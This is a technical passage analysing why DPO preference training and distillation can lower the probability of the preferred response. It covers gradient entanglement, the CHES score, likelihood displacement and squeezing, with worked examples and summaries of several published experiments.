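Here $\|g\|^2$ is the squared length of a gradient, which is its inner product with itself. The term $C\|g_+\|^2$ is the rise the chosen response would get from an imitation step with the same multiplier. The inner product term is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the two gradients point in similar directions, parameter changes that make the rejected response less likely also make the chosen one less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

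The margin changes by $\delta_+-\delta_-\approx C\|g_+-g_-\|^2$, which is never negative. The loss on the pair therefore improves whatever happens to the chosen response.

As an example, take a student with only two parameters, with $g_+=(1,\,0)$ and $g_-=(1.5,\,1.32)$. The squared lengths are 1 and 4, and the inner product is 1.5. Then

$$\delta_+\approx C(1-1.5)=-0.5C,\qquad \delta_-\approx C(1.5-4)=-2.5C.$$

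Both responses become less likely, and the margin grows by $2C$. If the inner product were 0.5 instead, the chosen response would rise by $0.5C$ and the rejected one would fall by $3.5C$.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to the size of the inner product:

| Inner product $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
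| Between them, with $\|g_+\|^2$ the smaller | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with $\|g_-\|^2$ the smaller | Rises further | Rises |

It can't be larger than both, because an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths.

The condition for a fall is easier to read in terms of the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The chosen response falls when

$$\cos(g_+,g_-)>\frac{\|g_+\|}{\|g_-\|}.$$

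In the example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio of gradient lengths is 0.5. A cosine is never above 1, so the probability of the chosen response can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the longer gradient.

Both changes contain the same factor $C$, so a different $\beta$ or step size affects how far the log-probabilities move in this step but not their direction. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation for probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which multiplies each change by the response's current probability and leaves the conditions unchanged.

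The calculation covers one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Trainers usually process many pairs at once and use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the change to each parameter. The conditions are therefore only a rough guide to the direction of training.

### Why separate parameters would prevent the fall

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose that a response is a single token and that training can change every logit freely. The difference $g_+-g_-$ is then +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. If the two tokens have probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, the changes are

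$$\delta_+\approx C(1-p_++p_-),\qquad \delta_-\approx -C(1+p_+-p_-).$$

Since $p_+$ is at most 1, the chosen token never loses probability. With $p_+=0.05$ and $p_-=0.60$, its log-probability rises by $1.55C$ and that of the rejected token falls by $0.45C$. The direction does not even depend on the step being small, because raising one logit and lowering another always increases the first token's share of the total. (Yuan and colleagues print the formula for $\delta_+$ with the signs of the two probabilities reversed in their main text, and correctly in their appendix.)

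The same argument would apply to long responses if a model had a separate logit for every possible response. So with a single training pair, the probability of the teacher's response can fall only if some parameters affect several responses at once.

A single shared parameter is enough for a DPO step to lower the chosen token's probability. In an invented example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3 (chosen), 0.1 (rejected) and 0.6 (a third token), and increasing the parameter by one unit raises their logits by 1, 0 and 2 respectively. This widens the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens, so a DPO step increases the parameter. But the average logit, weighted by probability, rises by $0.3\times1+0.6\times2=1.5$ per unit, and a token's log-probability falls if its logit rises by less than this average. The chosen token's log-probability therefore changes at a rate of $1-1.5=-0.5$ and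 the rejected token's at $-1.5$, while the third token's rises at $2-1.5=0.5$.

In a real model, a final layer computes all the logits at each position by multiplying one vector, the hidden state $h$, by a matrix. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability still rises if training changes only this layer, assuming that imitation has left the probability spread evenly over $M$ tokens. The inner product is then $-\|h\|^2/M$, and both squared lengths are $\|h\|^2(M-1)/M$. The even spread doesn't seem essential, because while $h$ stays fixed, the changes are those for free logits multiplied by $\|h\|^2$, whatever the probabilities are.

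The guarantee no longer holds once training can also change the hidden state. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The probability of the chosen token dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. For Llama-3-8B, with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected, it fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Neither long responses nor interference between training examples can explain these drops. Razin and colleagues attribute them to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

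### A theorem that predicts a rise

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a theorem that seems to rule out the fall in the probability of the teacher's response. A response's true winning probability is how often it beats the responses it is paired with. Its implied winning probability is how often it should beat them according to the student's current implicit rewards. According to the theorem, a DPO step makes the response more likely if the true probability is higher than the implied one, and less likely if it is lower.

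In distillation, the teacher's response usually wins every comparison in the dataset, so its winning probability is 1. The implied probability is $\sigma(\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5 and stays below 1 however large $\Delta$ becomes. The theorem therefore predicts that the teacher's response becomes more likely at every step, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ as training proceeds.

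The proof reaches this result by leaving out the interaction between responses. Its formula for the change contains only the squared gradient of the response itself. For a single pair in which the teacher wins, it reduces to

$$\delta_+\approx C\|g_+\|^2,$$

which is the formula of Yuan and colleagues without the inner product. The theorem also implies that a response outside the dataset keeps exactly the same probability. That can't be true in general, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. It is best read as a description of what the comparisons alone would do to a response if the student could adjust it independently.

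Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on 64 prompts, with chosen and rejected responses from GPT-4o. They first took one gradient step on each pair separately and measured the result. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the theorem predicts. A lightly edited version of the chosen response also became more likely, while an unrelated response hardly changed. They then took one step on all the pairs together, and many chosen responses became less likely.

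Extending the one-step calculation to a batch shows how this can happen. If $g_{i+}$ and $g_{i-}$ are the gradients for pair $i$, the chosen response of that pair changes by

$$\delta_{i+}\approx\sum_j C_j\,\langle g_{i+},\,g_{j+}-g_{j-}\rangle.$$

Only the term with $j=i$ comes from the pair itself. In a large batch, the other terms can together lower the probability of a response even when its own pair would raise it.

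Kim and colleagues attribute the falls to pairs with related meanings. This is plausible, but they did not compare batches of related and unrelated pairs. Their formula for the joint step adds up the gradients, although they describe averaging them. If they did add them up, the joint step was probably much larger than a step on one pair, and its size could have caused some of the falls.

### Shared tokens and small edits

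The gradient of a response is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, because its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The inner product between two responses is therefore a sum over all pairs of tokens:

$$\langle g_+,g_-\rangle=\sum_i\sum_j\langle g_{+,i},\,g_{-,j}\rangle.$$

When both responses contain the same token after similar text, the two token gradients are nearly the same, so their inner product is large and positive. Where the responses contain different tokens after the same text, the inner product tends to be negative. If two long responses differ in only one word, the inner product for the whole response is a sum of many positive terms and few negative ones. It can therefore be large even though the gradients point in opposite directions at the word that differs.

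Yuan and colleagues study this case in detail, with two responses of equal length that differ only at position $m$. Their calculation gives a different result for each part of the chosen response:

- Before position $m$, the text is the same in both responses, so the gradients cancel and nothing changes.
- At position $m$, the chosen token becomes more likely, by the formula for free logits.
- After position $m$, the tokens are the same but the text before them differs, and the chosen response's tokens become less likely.

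The fall after position $m$ depends on an assumption that Yuan and colleagues take from earlier work by Pal and colleagues. They assume that the student finds the shared continuation easier to predict after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the student's probabilities over the vocabulary at one of these later positions, in the chosen and rejected responses. If the token that actually follows is $k$, its log-probability in the chosen response changes by approximately

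$$C\sum_v\big(\mathbf{1}[v=k]-s_+(v)\big)\big(s_-(v)-s_+(v)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=k]$ is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The assumption makes this zero or negative.

Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one, with the rest on a single alternative. The change is then

$$C\big[0.1\times(-0.2)-0.1\times0.2\big]=-0.04C.$$

If the two competing tokens at position $m$ are equally likely, the chosen one gains $C$. Twenty-five later tokens that each change by $-0.04C$ cancel this gain, and more than twenty-five make the whole response less likely.

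Free logits never produce a fall in probability, but this calculation does. It applies the gradients from both responses to a single set of logits at each later position, even though the text before that position differs. Sharing the logits is a simple stand-in for a network that uses the same parameters in both contexts. With separate logits for each context, the later tokens of the chosen response would become more likely.

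Text that two responses share before they differ can also do harm in a real network. If the responses differ only in their last token, a training step moves that token's probability in the right direction, but it also changes the parameters that predict all the earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues note that when the shared opening is long, these side effects together are more likely to outweigh the gain on the last token.

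One experiment tested the effect of tokens shared by the chosen and rejected responses, using GPT-2 small after an imitation stage. Each prompt was a tweet, the chosen response named its sentiment correctly, and the rejected response named the opposite sentiment. The datasets differed only in the fixed words around the label.

| Chosen response for a positive tweet | Cosine between the two gradients | Chosen log-probability |
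|---|---|---|
| "Positive." | Soon negative | Rose |
| "Positive sentiment." | Positive | Fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Positive and higher | Fell further |

The shared words carry no information about which response is better, but adding them made the preferred response's probability fall instead of rise. Yuan and colleagues compared gradients token by token for one pair from another dataset, which also had shared words before the label. The cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients was below zero for "positive" against "negative" and close to 1 for some of the shared words.

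However, the paper reports that the chosen responses became less likely in the two datasets with added words, even though the theory's condition for a fall was not met. It suggests that the approximation for small steps is too loose. Interference between pairs could also be a reason, since every response in a dataset uses the same few words and the condition ignores the other pairs in the batch. Either way, the experiment supports the link between shared tokens and the fall in probability better than it supports the exact threshold.

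### Gradients in larger models

Yuan and colleagues also ran DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass through the data, with a $\beta$ of 0.1. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both tended to fall, with the rejected one falling further. They also show a run in which both rose. In each case, the two log-probabilities tended to move up and down together from step to step while the margin grew. The chosen summaries did not come from a single strong teacher, so these runs are evidence about the mechanism but don't test distillation itself.

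*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured gradients for Llama 3-8B after an imitation stage, using test pairs from UltraFeedback. In some pairs, the two responses are nearly the same. For example, one chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected one leaves out three words and a pair of commas. The inner product of the two responses' gradients was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and smaller than the squared length of the rejected response's gradient for 81.7%.

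They do not report how often the inner product exceeded the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, which is the condition for that response's probability to fall, but their figures give an upper limit. In the other 18.3% of pairs, the inner product is at least the squared length of the rejected response's gradient, so neither response's probability would fall. The pair's own gradients would therefore lower the chosen response's probability at the first step in at most $71.4-18.3=53.1\%$ of pairs. The average chosen log-probability on the test set nevertheless fell after DPO, probably in part because of later steps and interactions between pairs.

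The source of the rejected response matters as well. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports cosines for 120 pairs of responses that GPT-2 large had generated, and they were close to zero. For a model's own samples, this is the expected result. The average gradient over responses sampled from the student is zero, by the identity that Pan and colleagues use to relate DPO to imitation. It follows that, for any fixed chosen response,

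$$\mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim\pi_\theta}\langle g_+,g_-\rangle=\langle g_+,0\rangle=0.$$

If the rejected responses came from the student as it was at the start of the preference stage, their average effect on the probability of the teacher's response is zero at the first step. If we count only each pair's own gradients, that probability should then rise on average, though it can still fall for individual pairs. This result stops holding as the student changes and its old samples no longer represent what it would write.

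A simplified model of distillation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) helps to show when the teacher's response falls instead. It describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and the student's training by a list of weights $v$:

$$\log\pi_v(y\mid x)-\log S(y\mid x)=v^{\top}\phi(x,y)-\log Z_v(x).$$

Here $S$ is the student before the preference stage, and $Z_v(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A DPO step moves $v$ in the direction from the rejected response's features to the chosen one's. The term $\log Z_v(x)$ cancels from the margin but remains in the log-probability of the chosen response. For a small first step, this term changes by approximately the dot product of the step and the average features of the student's responses. The teacher's response therefore becomes more likely only if its features lie further in the direction of the step than that average.

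Suppose length is the only feature, and the rejected response has 100 words, the teacher's response 200 and the student's average response 300. Because the teacher's response is longer than the rejected one, the training step raises the student's average length above 300 words, which makes the teacher's 200-word response less likely. If the rejected response were typical of the student, at 300 words, the step would lower the student's average length and make the teacher's response more likely.

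### Other margin-based losses

The same calculation works for the whole family of margin-based losses, including those that add a separate term for the chosen response. Only the weights on the two gradients change:

$$\delta_+\approx\eta\big(d_+\|g_+\|^2-d_-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\big),$$
$$\delta_-\approx\eta\big(d_+\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-d_-\|g_-\|^2\big).$$

The weights $d_+$ and $d_-$ come from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities. In DPO they are equal. When $d_+$ is larger than $d_-$, the probability of the chosen response rises more easily, but the probability of the rejected one falls less easily.

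In the numerical example, with squared lengths of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, the chosen response becomes more likely if $d_+/d_-$ is above 1.5, and the rejected response becomes less likely if the ratio is below $4/1.5\approx2.67$. A ratio of 2 meets both conditions, with changes proportional to +0.5 and −1. When the inner product is positive, there is always some ratio at which the chosen response doesn't become less likely and the rejected response doesn't become more likely, but that ratio differs from pair to pair. Yuan and colleagues base one of their proposed remedies on this.

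They compared several existing losses on TL;DR, and the results for Mistral 7B largely agree with the ratios:

| Loss | Ratio $d_+/d_-$ | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and R-DPO | 1 | Fell |
| SimPO and IPO, which average over tokens | Rejected length divided by chosen length | Average per token fell |
| SPPO, which sets a separate target for each response | Above 1 | Rose |
| CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which add a reward for the chosen response | Higher because of the added reward | Rose |

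R-DPO corrects for length by adding a constant to each pair's margin. The constant changes the size of a step but not the relative weight of the two responses' gradients, so it doesn't prevent the probability of the teacher's response from falling.

For SimPO and IPO, the condition is the same as for DPO, except that each gradient is divided by the length of its response. This helps when one response has a much larger gradient because it contains more tokens, but not when the gradients are similar in other respects. The average log-probability per token still fell for both responses. Another loss, KTO, has two adjustable weights that set the ratio, so Yuan and colleagues make no general prediction for it.

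These runs show whether a loss raises the chosen log-probability, which is a separate matter from whether it produces a better student.

### Whether imitation makes a fall more likely

The chosen response can fall only if its gradient is shorter than the rejected response's, and the imitation stage may bring this about. For free logits, the squared length of the gradient of a token with probability $p$ is

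$$(1-p)^2+\sum_{v}p_v^2,$$

where the sum covers all the other tokens. This approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. If the remaining probability is on a single alternative, raising $p$ from 0.67 to 0.90 reduces the squared length from about 0.22 to 0.02. Imitation makes exactly this kind of change to the teacher's responses.

In the numerical example, the chosen response's gradient had a length of 1, the rejected response's gradient had a length of 2, and the cosine between them was 0.75. Suppose that before imitation the chosen response's gradient had a length of 1.8, and the other two values were the same. A DPO step before imitation would have raised the chosen response's log-probability by $C(3.24-2.70)=0.54C$. After imitation, the step lowers it by $0.5C$.

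This is an inference, since none of these studies measured the gradients at different amounts of imitation. It also leaves out the effect of imitation on the rejected response. Yang and colleagues found that most responses, both chosen and rejected, had high log-probabilities after imitation, so both gradients may have become shorter. If the responses share most of their tokens, the ratio of the two lengths may hardly change. Even with the other quantities fixed, the fall in the example is largest when the chosen response's gradient has a length of 0.75, and it shrinks towards zero as the gradient gets shorter than that.

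The preference stage itself could increase the imbalance. *InfoPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response's gradient becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero, while the chosen response's gradient shrinks. The formula for free logits supports a weaker version of this claim, in which a token's gradient gets longer as the token becomes less likely, but its squared length never exceeds 2. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ also makes every step smaller as the gap widens.

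Yang and colleagues list the imitation stage among the causes earlier researchers proposed for the fall. It can't be a necessary cause, because Razin and colleagues found similar falls in their single-token experiments when they skipped imitation. Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on TL;DR without first training on the summaries, although their chat models had already been through other fine-tuning. To find out whether imitation makes the fall more likely or larger, researchers would have to start the same preference stage from several points in one imitation run and compare the gradient lengths and cosines at each.

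## Where the lost probability goes

Any probability that the teacher's response loses goes to other responses, and whether this displacement is benign or catastrophic depends on how good those responses are. One of the two main explanations of which responses gain probability is based on how similar the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses are. The other is based on how unlikely the rejected response already was.

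### Experiments with one-word responses

Razin and colleagues also recorded which tokens gained probability in their single-token experiments. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement. After a short imitation stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt. They repeated this for ten prompts per pair of words and dropped any run in which the loss ever rose.

A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and versions that begin with a space. Moving probability between these tokens is harmless, but it is seriously harmful if the probability goes to a word with a different meaning.

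| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Benign gains | Catastrophic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Forms of "yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "no" | Forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Forms of "yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
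| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Forms of "yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest drop in probability, for Llama-3-8B's "Yes", was harmless because the model still answered yes, using a different token. Catastrophic shifts appeared only when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

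Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two points in training, and it often starts from a peak that the chosen token's probability reached only after DPO had begun. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was more probable after 100 steps than before DPO in every run that Razin and colleagues kept. They define displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, so those runs don't count as displacement.

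The harmful shifts were also temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, lower-case "no" had the largest gain instead, and after 100 steps the tokens with the largest gains in all six rows were forms of the chosen word. This is only partly reassuring, because preference training normally uses each pair once or a few times, which may be closer to step 5 than to step 100.

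### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

The matrix in a language model's final layer has one row for each token $z$, the token's unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of this row with the hidden state $h$. To raise the chosen token's logit relative to the rejected one's, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. Every other token's logit then changes in proportion to

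$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

The tokens that gain the most probability are therefore those whose unembeddings point in the direction of the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. This direction may differ from that of the chosen word's unembedding.

Suppose each unembedding had a single entry measuring how negative the word's meaning is, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If "No" is the chosen word and "Never" the rejected one, the difference between them is −0.5, and the step changes the hidden state by that amount. The logit of "No" then changes by −0.5, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real unembeddings have thousands of entries. Razin and colleagues found that the difference between the two vectors often had a large component unrelated to the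 chosen word, which can make other words more likely.

They prove that, for a pair of single tokens, the chosen token's log-probability falls more (or rises less) as this quantity grows:

$$\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how well the other tokens align with the direction of the step, with more weight on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The step also changes the unembeddings, and that change alone always raises the chosen token's probability. The chosen token becomes less likely only when the effect through the hidden state outweighs this increase.

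The proof assumes that training steps are extremely small and that training can set each hidden state freely. In a real network, hidden states are computed from shared parameters, so training can't change them independently.

### The CHES score

Responses of several tokens have a hidden state at every position, and the theory then depends on how similar these hidden states are. The exact expression compares every position in the chosen response with every position in both responses, and gives each comparison its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive in practice, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Let $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of response $y$, and add these up over each response:

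$$H_+=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\qquad H_-=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,y^-_{<k}}$$

The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\|H_+\|^2.$$

The first term is large when the two responses have similar hidden states. The second term subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself, so the score is high when the rejected response's overlap with the chosen one is large relative to that self-similarity. With $H_+=(3,1)$ and $H_-=(4,2)$, the score is $14-10=4$. With $H_-=(-1,4)$, it is $1-10=-9$, and the theory predicts much less displacement.

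The formula has the same form as the condition from gradient entanglement, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. It takes much less compute, since it requires only one forward pass of the student over each response and no gradients.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback, then took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained separate copies of three models on each set. For every model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more after training on sets with higher scores. The lowest-scoring sets made the chosen responses more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden states alone, did not predict the falls. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

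Part of this success may come from length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If every inner product were exactly 1, a 100-token chosen response paired with a 150-token rejected one would score $15{,}000-10{,}000=5{,}000$. Swapping the lengths would give $15{,}000-22{,}500=-7{,}500$. The high-scoring pairs did tend to have the longer rejected responses. Comparing the score with a plain difference in length would show how much the hidden states add, and Razin and colleagues do not report that comparison. For filtering data they use a version that replaces each sum with an average:

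$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-)=\left\langle\frac{H_+}{|y^+|},\frac{H_-}{|y^-|}\right\rangle-\left\|\frac{H_+}{|y^+|}\right\|^2$$

In the example with equal inner products, this version is zero whatever the lengths.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

For most prompts, nobody can sort all possible responses into good and bad. Unsafe requests are an exception, because a model either refuses or complies. Razin and colleagues therefore used such requests to test whether displacement does real harm.

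The experiment used 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour, with 15% set aside for testing. Two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two responses to every request. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. Since both chat models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

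One pass of DPO made the models refuse less, although it was meant to make them refuse more. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the test requests. The log-probability of the chosen refusals fell, and probability moved to responses that complied. This resembles the experiment with "No" and "Never", in which lowering the probability of one negative answer also lowered the probability of the other. Refusal rates also dropped when the models trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals.

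Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates the most.
- Adding an imitation term, which rewards the chosen response's log-probability directly, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.
- Replacing the pairs with refusals and non-refusals from a variety of other models, which human raters had labelled, made the chosen responses more likely and avoided the drop as well.

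The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, even though it had no access to the judge's labels. It kept only 5% of about 370 training pairs. That is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so the filtered run probably involved far less training than the others. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the filter kept more.

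### What carries over to a teacher's responses

The theory does not depend on who wrote the responses. A trainer can use the student's hidden states to compute CHES scores for pairs of teacher and student responses. The UltraFeedback test is fairly close to distillation because several models wrote its responses. In that test, training on pairs with high CHES scores lowered the probability of the chosen responses.

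The collapse in refusals is less likely to carry over to distillation. It happened when both responses in a pair came from one model and did the same thing in slightly different words, whereas a teacher's response usually differs from a weaker student's in both content and style. The human-labelled pairs are closer to distillation in this respect, because other models wrote them and the two responses clearly differed. With those pairs, the chosen responses became more likely.

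Some distillation pairs will still be very similar, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that share most of their steps. If the student learns to copy the teacher before writing the rejected responses, these may also differ from the chosen ones in only a few places.

Catastrophic displacement is also harder to define for ordinary questions. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO works well there. They leave open whether filtering by CHES score improves a general-purpose model.

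### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used DPO to train models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of several kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and unrelated English sentences. All of these became less likely as training went on, so the lost probability must have gone to responses they weren't tracking.

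Their answer comes from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Suppose training pushes down a rejected token $r$ at one position, and let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$. The step lowers the logit of $r$ by $a(1-p_r)$, where $a$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, and raises the logit of every other token by $a\,p_i$. The most probable token gets the largest boost. A token other than $r$ gains probability in a small step only if

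$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_r.$$

When the distribution has a high peak and $r$ is unlikely, the peak may be the only token that passes this test. The table shows an invented example with four tokens and $a=1$.

| Token | Before | After pushing down token D | After pushing down token A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

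Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.02 of probability, but token A gains 0.11. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. If C were the teacher's token, it would lose over a third of its probability. Pushing down A instead frees a lot of probability, which goes to all the other tokens.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in this simple setting, the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable other token always gains probability. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected token is less likely.

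The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. When both tokens follow exactly the same text, that push keeps the chosen token from losing probability, as with free logits. Squeezing therefore requires the two responses to have different text before the token, as they do at every position after they first differ. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit and leave the full interaction between the two pushes to later work.

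### Evidence for squeezing

If squeezing happens in real models, the most probable tokens should gain probability while all others lose it. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position of the chosen response. Over eight passes of DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, imitation had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

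This total shows that the model's predictions became much more peaked along the teacher's text, often at tokens other than the teacher's. It isn't the log-probability of any response the model would write, because at each position the model sees the teacher's text and not its own earlier picks.

ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself. This is some evidence that the loss was not harmless, because if probability had simply moved to other ways of saying the same thing, we would expect at least some of the rephrasings to gain. But ChatGPT wrote only a few of the many possible rephrasings, and others might have gained.

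Imitation before DPO may make the fall worse. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten passes of imitation, and the probability of the tracked responses fell faster after ten passes than after one. Squeezing could explain this, because imitation makes the model's predictions more peaked and rejected responses less likely, and both should strengthen squeezing. The comparison doesn't rule out gradient entanglement, since they did not measure the gradients.

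Some squeezing might help in distillation. If the student has learned to imitate the teacher, its most likely token is often the one the teacher would choose, and squeezing makes that token even more likely. The teacher's less predictable words would then lose probability, and so would its exact response. But Ren and Sutherland also saw models repeat phrases after DPO, and they suggest that the sharper predictions cause this.

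### Imitating the rejected response first

If the damage comes from pushing down unlikely responses, one remedy is to make those responses likely beforehand. Ren and Sutherland trained the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two passes of imitation. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the resulting model's answers to 1,000 test questions with those from the standard procedure. The table shows how often each judge preferred the new method.

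| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training the model to imitate rejected responses made it slightly worse at first, as expected, but DPO then improved it by more than it had lost. The total probability of the most probable tokens also rose more slowly than with the standard procedure, which supports the proposed mechanism. The judges disagree considerably about the size of the benefit. They did not compare repetitive responses, which were less common with the new method, so the figures may understate the benefit.

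Whether this is worth using in distillation depends on which model wrote the rejected responses. If the student wrote them, they are already fairly likely, and imitating them should change little. If a much weaker model wrote them, the student first has to learn bad answers and then rely on DPO to remove them.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already distinguishes from good ones. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, including pairs with easy negatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also pushes some responses down.

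### Curvature and sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, study the same simplified model of squeezing in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move in a given direction. They follow the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts all the probability on one token. Raising a response shrinks the residual, and pushing one down makes it grow. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each downward step multiplies the residual by about

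$$1+c\lambda,$$

where $c$ depends on the step size. High-curvature directions are mostly those that move probability between tokens that already have a lot of it, so pushing a response down causes the biggest changes there.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an existing training method that can slow this growth. Before each step, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that makes the loss worse, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. For a response that training pushes down, the factor becomes approximately

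$$1+c(\lambda-s\lambda^2),$$

where $s$ grows with the distance moved. With $c$ and $s$ both equal to 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.5 grows by 25% per step instead of 50%. A direction with a curvature of 0.05 hardly changes, growing by 4.75% instead of 5%.

Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the training time, so Luo and colleagues apply the temporary move only to the final layer, which adds 2 to 3%. When they trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B with SAM, the chosen responses became more likely and the most probable responses stopped gaining probability, as the theory predicts.

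Models trained with SAM were usually somewhat better than those trained with plain DPO. With Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR summaries, a judge preferred the DPO model's output to the pre-DPO model's 84.2% of the time, and adding SAM raised this to 89.6%. With Mistral 7B, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1 to 13.9, and the score on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, rose from 19.0 to 23.1. For Pythia, some values of the distance setting did worse than plain DPO. SAM can also help for reasons unrelated to squeezing, since people already use it to make ordinary training generalise better. The higher scores are therefore weaker evidence for the curvature account than the changes in probability are.

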